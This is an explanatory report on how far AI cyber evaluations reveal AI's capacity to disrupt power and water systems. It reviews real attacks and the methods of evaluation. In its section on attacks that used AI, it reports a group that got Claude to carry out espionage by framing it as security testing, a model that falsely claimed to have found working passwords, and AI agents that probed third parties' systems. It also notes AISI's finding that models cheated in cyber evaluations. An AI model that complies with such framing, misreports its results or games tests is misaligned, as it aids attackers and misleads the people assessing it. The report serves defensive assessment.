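# What AI cyber evaluations can and cannot show about physical disruption of infrastructure

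## The steps between a software flaw and a physical effect

An AI cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system carries out some part of a computer attack. AI companies, government institutes and university groups run these tests on new models, mostly to judge what a malicious user could do with them. Many of the tests involve ordinary computers. For example, the model looks for a flaw in a program, or breaks into a server and retrieves a file. Physical disruption means interrupting, degrading or damaging a real service or machine, such as a town's water supply, as opposed to gaining access to the computers behind it. An attacker has to complete several steps to get from a software flaw to physical disruption. These steps require different knowledge, and a good result on one is not automatically evidence about the next.

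A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause an effect on a target. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a working exploit, since many flaws sit in code that no outsider can reach or cause only a crash. Some intrusions need neither, because the attacker can log in with someone else's credentials. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, count this as exploitation too, though it involves no exploit in the narrower sense above.

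### How a plant is layered

Information technology (IT) covers an organisation's office computers, servers, accounts and data. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST counts building automation and transport systems as OT, along with factory systems. The most important part of OT for power and water is the industrial control system, which consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run a physical process.

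Any such system has a control loop at its lowest level. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to a pump, valve, breaker or motor. The controller is often a PLC (programmable logic controller), a small rugged computer that repeatedly reads the sensors, computes, and sends commands. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on real controllers, notes that a controller may accept a new value from an intruder but then overwrite it as its cycle repeats, or that the value may not affect the process at all.

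A hypothetical water utility has a river intake, a treatment works, a pumping station and a water tower on a hill. Engineers commonly sort a plant like this into the numbered levels of the Purdue model, which *MITRE ATT&CK® for Industrial Control Systems* (Alexander, Belisle and Steele, 2020) summarises. Level 4 is the office network, which the utility uses for billing, email and planning. Level 3 is operations management. Level 2 contains the operator screens, on which staff watch tank levels and change set points. Level 1 contains the controllers, and level 0 contains the sensors, pumps and valves. A boundary zone, a small network whose servers pass data between the office and the plant, should separate the two. NIST advises operators to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can connect, which leaves an office computer with no direct path to a controller.

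The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and is meant to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. At the utility, it might be a device that shuts off a chemical dosing pump when the concentration climbs too high. According to NIST, designers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the control system, but some modern designs let the two communicate. Assante and Lee think that putting both on the same network makes an attack much easier.

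OT also stays in service longer than office equipment and is harder to update. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT components. A plant may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and its owner has to test every software update before installing it. Older devices may lack passwords, encryption or error logs. An attacker benefits because known flaws stay unpatched longer and a controller may carry out commands from anyone who can reach it. But attacks are also harder because the equipment varies a great deal from site to site, much of it uses specialised communication protocols, and traffic on a control network is so regular that an unfamiliar message can stand out.

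### Intrusion first, then an attack on the process

In 2011 three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin described computer intrusions as a "kill chain", a series of steps, each giving the defender a chance to stop the attacker. Assante and Lee, both specialists in industrial security, thought this model described attacks on office networks well but attacks on industrial processes badly, so they proposed a version with two stages.

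In Stage 1, the intrusion, the attacker researches the target, prepares a tool or picks a route in, gains entry, sets up a channel for sending commands, and then explores the network for further systems, passwords and documents. This stage resembles espionage, and many intruders stop there because the information is worth more to them than an outage. Stage 1 is complete once the attacker has broken the security of the control system and can attack the physical process it runs.

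In Stage 2 the attacker develops a capability for that particular installation and tests it on similar or identical equipment before delivering, installing and triggering it. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly destroyed centrifuges in Iran, went through both stages. The Havex campaign collected data from thousands of sites and, as far as Assante and Lee could tell in 2015, never went past Stage 1.

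A second stage is needed because access to a control system does not come with an understanding of what it controls. Zhou and colleagues note that the same pump command may be a named item on one controller and a numbered location in memory on another. An intruder who has found the right command still has to know how fast the tank drains, what the safety system will do, and when an operator will step in. Some of this information is in engineering files on the office network or at a supplier, which is one reason Stage 1 matters so much to Stage 2. The rest takes trial and error, and an attacker who experiments on the live plant risks being detected. Assante and Lee therefore expect most attackers to work from stolen data and, for ambitious attacks, to acquire physical equipment to practise on. This can put a long delay between the break-in and the attack.

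How much of this an attacker needs depends on the aim. Assante and Lee consider it far easier to knock out a control system than to manipulate a process in a designed way or keep the option of striking again, though even the simple attack requires some testing. An attacker can also cause an outage by accident during Stage 1, because scanning a control network for devices may interrupt communications or make a communication card fail. The two-stage model is therefore more persuasive as an account of deliberate, predictable damage than as a claim that nothing physical can go wrong without long preparation.

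For more detail, analysts use ATT&CK for ICS, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. Alexander and colleagues trace its origin to the attacks on the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016. MITRE's existing catalogue for office networks could describe how such intruders got in, but it did not cover what they did once they could operate switches and circuit breakers. The industrial catalogue lists tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and techniques, which are the means. The October version has 12 tactics and 78 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The industrial catalogue introduced two of the tactics: impairing process control, and inhibiting the responses (alarms, protective devices, safety systems) that would otherwise correct a fault.

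The last tactic, impact, has twelve categories. Denial of view means that operators temporarily cannot see the state of the plant. Loss of view is lasting, and someone has to go to the equipment to restart it or run it by hand. Manipulation of view means that the screens show false information. Control has the same three variants, and other categories include loss of safety, loss of availability and damage to property. Not all twelve amount to physical disruption. A plant can keep pumping water after its operators lose their view of it, and the list also includes theft of operational information. The category for lost productivity and revenue covers losses from an attack on IT alone, without any Stage 2, where the operator has not separated the IT and operational networks. Because MITRE compiles the catalogue largely from public reports of real incidents, of which there are few, it is a better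 record of what attackers have done than of what they could do.

### Six links, and one utility

From these models one can take a chain of six links. To disrupt a physical service, an attacker has to:

1. find a vulnerability;
2. exploit it;
3. move through the network and persist in it;
4. reach the control system;
5. produce a physical effect;
6. make the effect last.

Persistence, in the third link, means keeping access to a network through reboots, password changes and clean-up. Stage 1 of Assante and Lee's model covers roughly the first four links. The last two links belong to Stage 2, including the development and testing done out of the victim's sight.

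At the invented utility, the attack might begin with the product that staff use to log in from home. The attacker finds a vulnerability in it, or reads about one that the utility has not yet patched, and builds or obtains an exploit that works on the version in use. This gives the attacker control of one computer on the office network, which can be used to send out bills but not to move water. From there, the attacker has to get into more accounts and machines and keep access to them for weeks, perhaps months, without alerting the IT staff. The most valuable thing the attacker finds during this time may well be a folder of engineering drawings.

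The attacker then has to cross into the plant's network. The boundary zone allows few connections, so the attacker looks for one already in legitimate use, such as a maintenance contractor's remote link. That link leads to an operator's workstation, which can send commands to the controllers. The attacker sends a command, the controller accepts it, and the pumps that fill the tower stop.

This is a physical effect, but hardly a disruption yet. The tower still holds several hours of water, so customers notice nothing. A low-level alarm sounds, and an operator calls a technician, who drives to the pumping station and starts the pumps by hand. To make the taps run dry, the attacker has to keep the pumps off until the tower is empty, while staff work to restart them. The attacker might do this by showing operators false readings or by damaging a part that takes weeks to replace. Both require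 knowledge of this particular plant, which the flaw in the login product does not provide.

Attackers can sometimes skip steps. A stolen password lets them skip the first two, and a controller that the utility has connected directly to the internet lets them skip most of the first four. Assante and Lee say attackers can also skip steps if they get their information about a plant by breaking into another company. The difficulty of the whole attack therefore depends as much on the victim as on the attacker's skill.

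### The kinds of test

The oldest and cheapest kind of test is a set of knowledge questions with graded answers. Many evaluations took this form in 2023, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The questions can cover every step from software flaw to physical effect, because an examiner can ask about pumps as easily as about passwords. They measure what a model knows, but not whether it can act on that knowledge.

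The other tests require the model to act through a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model and harness together are often called an agent. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent solves a self-contained hacking puzzle by retrieving a hidden string, which a program can check quickly and objectively. AISI has a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, which test skills such as vulnerability research, exploitation and cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such tasks seldom go beyond the first two links, finding and exploiting a flaw. According to Ghanem, they usually run only on Linux servers, let every machine see every other, contain few false trails and have nobody monitoring the network, among other limitations. Finding the string is therefore little evidence that the agent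 could have caused a physical effect. The result is also all or nothing unless the testers add checkpoints or read the logs to see how far the agent got.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can stage and score an attack of many steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses one range for a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Ranges can therefore test the steps from exploiting a flaw to reaching the control system, and a range with emulated controllers can also simulate a physical effect. But AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in early 2025, began with the attacker already inside the network, so they did not test the initial break-in. Many ranges also have no active defender, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded less often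 when AI defenders were present. Persistence is hard to test because real campaigns can go on for years, much longer than a test run.

Hardware testbeds cover roughly the steps that come after those in a range. A testbed is a laboratory installation with real controllers and equipment, used in place of a live plant. Zhou and colleagues connect commercial controllers to simulated physical processes and record how far an agent gets on a scale of six flags. The first three are for discovering the controller's service, reading valid data from it and getting it to accept a new value. The fourth requires changing a value that the process actually uses. For the fifth, a warning condition must persist for a set time, and for the sixth, the agent must achieve the full harmful objective and sustain it for longer. A testbed like this covers commanding the controller, producing an effect and making it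 last, but it doesn't test the break-in, because the agent starts with a network connection to the controller. The process is also a simplified model of a plant.

Human-uplift studies measure how much an AI system adds to what a person can do. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the system and compare the results. Ghanem describes the ideal as a statistically careful study whose participants resemble the attackers the testers are worried about. Such a study could in principle cover any link. But the participants need something to attack, usually a puzzle, a range or a testbed, and the study also omits whatever that setting leaves out.

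## What past attacks on power and water needed, with and without AI

Tests on puzzles, ranges and testbeds are informative about infrastructure only if they cover the steps that attackers find hard. The best evidence of which steps are hard is the short record of real attacks. Some of the most instructive cases hit a uranium enrichment plant, a refinery and a fuel pipeline rather than power or water systems. In each case, it matters whether the attacker needed a new vulnerability, meaning one the maker had not yet fixed.

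### Attacks built for one installation

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, went through nearly the whole chain. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* attributes it to the US and Israel, as most accounts do, though neither government has acknowledged it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that the malware used four previously unknown vulnerabilities in Windows. It probably reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz on a removable drive, since the control network had no internet connection. The malware searched for one particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives, and where it found a match, it changed the speed of the centrifuges for short periods while showing operators recorded normal readings. This went on for about a year. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about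 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but enrichment continued. The Symantec analysts thought the developers must have had the plant's design documents and a test installation with the same equipment.

The attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors on 23 December 2015 needed much less. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by Assante, Lee and Tim Conway, describes the attack. The attackers sent staff infected documents, spent six months or more in the companies' networks, and collected passwords for the remote connection to the control systems, which required no second proof of identity. They then opened breakers with the operators' own control software, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. They did not need a new vulnerability for any of this. They also put a lot of work into prolonging the outage by corrupting the devices that carried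 commands to the substations, wiping computers and flooding a call centre with calls. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

A year later, on 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour through a single transmission substation. Investigators have not publicly settled how they got in, but they had been in the operator's network for at least several weeks. Malware sent the commands using the protocols that substation equipment normally uses, so opening the breakers required no vulnerability, as in the earlier attack. The malware also included a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that cut the current when a line develops a fault. It exploited a flaw that the manufacturer had fixed in 2015, but a programming mistake kept it from working. Slowik (2019), then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued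 in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the relays were the main target. In his account, operators would have restored power by hand to equipment that had lost its protection, and the next fault could have destroyed some of it. He inferred this from the code and the order of events, so it remains an interpretation, though it would explain why anyone built such an elaborate tool for a one-hour outage.

In 2017 attackers used malware known as Triton to target the safety system of a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Giles (2019) reported in *MIT Technology Review* that they had been in the company's office network since 2014. They exploited a new vulnerability in the safety controllers, on which staff had left a physical key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system responded with two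 emergency shutdowns. Staff took the first for an equipment failure and found the malware only after the second. The attackers apparently did not intend to shut down the plant, and they never created unsafe conditions that the safety system failed to react to.

### A pipeline stopped from the office side, and long stays that stopped nothing

Colonial Pipeline carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In late April 2021, criminals logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. On 7 May they hit the company's office systems with ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment. Colonial's managers did not know how far the intruders had got, so they shut down the whole pipeline, and they began restarting it five days later. Petrol stations ran dry in several states. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached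 the control system, so the attackers had needed roughly the first three links to cause one of the largest disruptions on record.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into the networks of US infrastructure organisations, including energy, water, transport and communications providers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners reported in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that the group had kept access to some victims' office networks for at least five years. It usually gets in through flaws in internet-facing network equipment, mostly known ones but sometimes new, and then uses stolen passwords and tools already installed on the machines. It stayed in the network of a small public power and water utility in Massachusetts for about 300 days and, according to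 Dragos, took data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid.

The group has not caused any publicly known disruption. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to cause one in a crisis or war, partly because its targets have little value for ordinary spying. If that inference about intent is right, the group has chosen not to cause an outage, and the lack of one is not evidence that it could not take the last steps.

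### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency response teams, has published the most detailed reconstruction available of any recent attack on energy. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first against the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers involved to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, but ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

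Every wind and solar site had a device that served as both a firewall and an entry point for remote users. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, all of these devices were reachable from the internet and allowed certain accounts to log in with only a password. The attackers erased the logs, so exactly how they got in is unknown. Some of the devices had previously had serious known flaws. Companies in the sector also often use the same password at many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several.

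Behind the edge device, much of the equipment still had its default passwords. The attackers logged in and loaded corrupted software onto controllers or deleted files the controllers needed. At some sites they had prepared an operator's computer three weeks earlier. Where such a computer had a non-default password, they failed to guess it and left the machine undamaged.

The grid operators lost communication with the sites and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. Even losing the output of all 30 sites would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time.

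The large heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, was a much more serious target, and someone had spent much longer on it. Suspicious activity began between March and May 2025. In July, an intruder stole the plant's database of user accounts. The intruder also looked repeatedly at machines whose names suggested control software. Suspicious activity resumed late in the year, but investigators could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible.

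On 29 December the attackers used their administrator rights to send a wiper, malware that destroys files, to computers across the network. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security product, which watches for changes to decoy files, stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly changed version that day, which also failed. They had been inside for months, but their attack failed in the office network, so it does not show whether they could have disrupted the heat supply.

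The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people, and they reached it by accident or improvisation. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route back to one of the wind farms, where the grid operator communicated with its equipment through a mobile-data router. The router's SIM card belonged to a private APN, a mobile network separate from the public internet. From 18 December the attackers scanned this network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default administrator password and was connected to the plant's control network.

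The attackers spent about a week exploring. They tried and failed to log in to the plant's firewall. They scanned the network on a Sunday and connected to three controllers on Christmas Day, probably to study them. On 29 December they stopped controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the process water treatment shut down at about 7 a.m., and so did the combined production of heat and electricity. The attackers also reset ten network devices, and the timing of the requests shows that they had automated the resets. They failed to connect to some motor drives, most likely because they had not learned enough about them.

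Staff started repairs at about 7.30, while the attackers still had access. They reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups. The stoppage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor power. Maintenance was under way that day, and the plant at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event only for information. If CERT Polska had not known about the other attacks, this one could easily have been recorded as human error, and other attacks may have been recorded that way.

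This account describes no new vulnerability, but it does not rule one out, because the investigators could not determine how the attackers got the router's changed password. The essential weakness was a network setting that let any device on the private network contact any other. Surveys of companies with similar networks suggested that this setting was common in Poland.

### Exposed controllers, 2023 to 2026

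An attacker needs even less when a controller is directly on the internet. In November 2023, attackers got into one at a US water facility. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) reported that the utility took the system offline and ran it by hand, with no known risk to the water supply. Three days later, CISA (2023) and its partners attributed a series of such attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

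A much larger wave of attacks followed in the summer of 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States. From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected to controllers exposed to the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords, which locked operators out. The agencies reported losses of pressure and some flooding. The severity at each utility depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. At least one organisation found that its control programs had changed at several sites. The agencies also noted that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, so a method that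 worked at one could work at others.

CISA (2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It warned that even well-run utilities might be exposed through unrecorded mobile modems installed by a supplier. In Minnesota the attackers hit about 30 systems in one night and morning. State police judged in a memo, quoted by Lyngaas (2026) in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has US officials on edge*, that the attackers probably wanted to contaminate the water by lowering the pressure. Nobody reported contamination. One Minnesota treatment plant was offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026).

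SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA later counted more than 100 exposed systems targeted in July, with reports from at least 12 states, and concluded that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the flooding and boil-water notices. The most likely explanation is that "significant" refers to how many people went without water and for how long, and that manual operation kept both low.

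Responsibility for the July wave is unsettled. The FBI and EPA named nobody, though two groups linked to Iran claimed the Minnesota attack. The US government had attributed similar attacks to Iranian-affiliated hackers in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI and CISA, 2026), which it updated only days before. According to Mondaq's summary, those hackers altered control programs, and also falsified operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic. These are attempts at the fifth and sixth links, and are more worrying than changing a password.

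A British power plant was offline for four days in the same month. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it. Four days is long compared with the other cases, but the effect on supply was negligible. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". No one has published how the attackers got in, how long they had access or what damage they did, and the link to Iran comes from unnamed sources. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers kept the plant down for four days or whether its owner took that long to check it before restarting.

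An attack outside power and water had a much larger physical effect. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the temperature settings of refrigeration systems at about 700 French shops and other sites. The Greek-language Proto Thema article *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, reports that some freezers went from −27°C to more than 50°C, food spoiled, and at least 15 fires broke out. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Freezers are simple enough that an attacker can ruin their contents by raising the temperature, without studying each site, and one method may work on hundreds of similar units. It is harder to damage many treatment works or turbines at once.

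The 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, should probably not count as a cyberattack, though many articles and policy documents still cite it as one. That February, the Pinellas County sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over an operator's screen and raised the sodium hydroxide setting more than a hundredfold before an operator put it back. Two years later, the former city manager said it was likely an employee error, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion.

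### Which links were hard

| Case | Way in | Time inside | Effect | New vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Probably a removable drive | About a year | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected documents, stolen passwords | Six months or more | 225,000 customers, several hours | No |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Unsettled | At least several weeks | Part of Kyiv, about an hour | No |
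| Triton, 2017 | Through the office network | About three years | Two emergency shutdowns | Yes |
| Colonial, 2021 | Old account, password only | About a week | Pipeline shut for five days | No |
| Volt Typhoon | Flaws in network equipment | Five years or more at some victims | None known | Sometimes |
| Poland, wind and solar | Edge devices, password only | About three weeks at some sites | Remote control lost, generation unaffected | Unknown |
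| Poland, large heat plant | Edge device, password only | Months | Wiper blocked | None reported |
| Poland, smaller heat plant | Wind farm, then a default password | Eleven days | Turbine stopped briefly | None established |
| US water, 2026 | Controllers on the internet | Unpublished | Pressure loss, flooding, manual operation | None reported |
| UK generator, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Four days offline | Unpublished |

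Many of these disruptions, including those at the US water utilities and most of what happened in Poland, began with a default password or an exposed device. In Ukraine in 2015 and at Colonial, the attackers instead used real users' working passwords. In nearly all of the cases, weak control over who could log in helped the attackers more than any software flaw did. New vulnerabilities clearly mattered in only two of the attacks with a physical effect, Stuxnet and Triton. These were also the two in which the attackers wanted to make a well-protected process misbehave in a way they had designed.

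Finding and exploiting flaws still matters. Attackers who cannot get into a network do not usually produce a published incident, so the record leaves out most failures at the first two links. The record also leans towards small sites. A default password gives access to a village pumping station more often than to a national grid control room, where an attacker may well need something like Volt Typhoon's means.

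Some of the most sophisticated attempts failed at or near the end. The Triton attackers set off the safety system they wanted to disable, and the 2016 malware in Ukraine opened the breakers but never disabled the relays. Security software on office computers stopped the attack on the large Polish plant, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard it is to control a heating process. Stuxnet is a counterexample, since the attackers manipulated the process for months without anyone noticing, with two governments' resources if the usual attribution is right. The pattern of late failure seems to apply to subtle effects. Attackers who just wanted to switch something off, as in Ukraine in 2015 or at the smaller Polish plant, generally succeeded.

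The attackers did not manage to keep services off. Staff in Ukraine closed breakers by hand, the Polish plant reloaded its backups, and US water utilities switched to manual operation. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told a House committee in November 2026 that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized" and had done minimal damage, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). He also warned that poorly protected systems could lead to far worse consequences.

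At least one Iranian group, CyberAv3ngers, seems to be working on this problem. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it had spent 18 months building servers that run genuine engineering software for several makes of controller (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs*, 2026). In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens, and now it copies control programs, rewrites them and falsifies readings. It reached the controllers without a new vulnerability and has put its effort into manipulating the physical process, which suggests that access was not what limited it.

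The evidence for the third pattern, disruption without touching the control system, comes largely from Colonial. This kind of disruption happens when a service cannot run without its office computers, or when managers stop the service because they cannot rule out something worse. An attacker cannot count on either. In 2012 the Shamoon malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, but the company kept pumping oil. In finance there is no separate machinery to reach, and thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 by sending fraudulent payment orders. For power and water, an attack on office systems alone can have a very large effect, but how large depends mostly on the victim's decisions.

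### Attacks that used AI

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got Claude to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

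Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data, while people made a handful of decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model relied mainly on common, publicly available tools and sometimes wrongly reported that it had found working passwords. These figures come only from Anthropic, which released little technical evidence for others to check. The aim was espionage, and Anthropic reported no attempt to disrupt anything, so the case is evidence only about the first three links.

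A campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 came closer to a plant. The security company Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to examine those concerning a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them scripts written by AI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the unidentified attacker used Claude to plan and carry out the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. The main script was 17,000 lines long and consisted of known techniques, which Claude revised as attempts failed.

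The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office. According to Dragos, Claude identified the server as a gateway to industrial equipment and a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and no real knowledge of it. The gateway's login page required a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default and victim-specific passwords, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system.

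This is the best public evidence that AI can help an attacker at the fourth link. A person who knows nothing about water works might have overlooked that server, but the model singled it out within hours of entering the network. Dragos says this kind of work normally takes much longer. That is plausible, but Dragos gives no comparison with a human team on the same network. It also sells the remedy it recommends, network monitoring for industrial sites.

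The automated attempts on the Mexican gateway failed, but they might have succeeded if it had had a default password. A default password on one controller was enough to let attackers into the smaller Polish heating plant. The Mexican case shows that a decent password stopped this attack, but it gives little idea of what the model would have done once past the gateway. Dragos thinks current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

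In the Polish campaign, CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written one function in the wiper used against the manufacturer. The function differed in style from the rest of the script and had nonsensical comments. It overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but was slower than overwriting the whole file would have been. This attack was on office computers, and CERT Polska reported no such code in the attack that stopped the turbine.

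No investigator or government has publicly attributed a physical disruption of power or water to AI. The FBI, EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their notices on the July water attacks, and the methods they described were simple enough not to need it. In several cases in 2026, AI agents being tested broke into or probed third parties' real systems, but these incidents were on computer networks and did not disrupt a physical service.

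Investigators can rarely see what help an attacker had, so the lack of attribution is weaker evidence than it may seem. Anthropic knew about GTG-1002 because the group used its service, and Gambit had the attacker's own files. In Poland, CERT Polska's laboratory took apart the controller the attackers had used to enter the heating plant but could not recover any data from it. The damaged controller would have looked the same whether or not the attackers had asked a model how to stop a turbine.

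## Finding a flaw and turning it into a working exploit

Most published results on AI and hacking concern the first two links, finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Testers score at least four different achievements across these links, and a model can be very good at one and poor at the next. Press reports tend to treat finding and exploiting a vulnerability as one skill.

### What testers count as success

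The easiest step is pointing out code that looks wrong. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for such code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces, before anyone has checked it. Reviewers then have to check whether each candidate is real, so the usual score is the share they confirm.

Proving a flaw by causing a crash is harder. The model writes an input that makes the program fail, and the testers run it on both the flawed and repaired versions. If only the flawed version crashes, the model has very probably hit the intended flaw. A script can do this check without human judgement. But a crash shows only that the flaw exists and that an input can reach it.

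A working exploit makes the program do something the attacker has chosen. Testers often put a random secret where the program should have no access, and check whether the model can read it. Attackers also want exploits to work reliably, since they may get only one attempt. ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, replays the more advanced exploits several times with the program's memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

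Finally, the exploit has to work on the version the target runs, with the target's settings and defences. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect that just rebuilding the operating system with different settings would break some of the exploits they describe. Few tests measure whether an AI can meet this requirement, because the testers usually choose the version themselves and often switch off some of its defences.

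### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI's narrow suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks, which are scored on whether the model retrieves a hidden string, so the score does not separate finding a weakness from exploiting it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and made it available only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. According to Digital Watch, AISI later gave Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4 per cent. The order of the two models means little, because the 2.8-point gap between them is smaller than the 4.4-point gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores.

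AISI also uses the suite to estimate each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets the rate at 80 per cent. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

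Each model could use at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. AISI says results under this cap understate what models can do, since they succeed more often with more tokens. But without the cap, the models solve so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks by METR, a research non-profit, so the pace doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

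The suite is now too easy to settle this. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Any time-horizon estimate for these models therefore depends heavily on a handful of tasks, for which AISI has few human timings.

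AISI had not published a newer estimate by late November 2026, but two of its July findings affect how to read the old one. It found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so retrieving the string does not always show that a model has the skill being tested. It also found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers can expect unrestricted access to a given level of skill about half a year after closed models first reach it.

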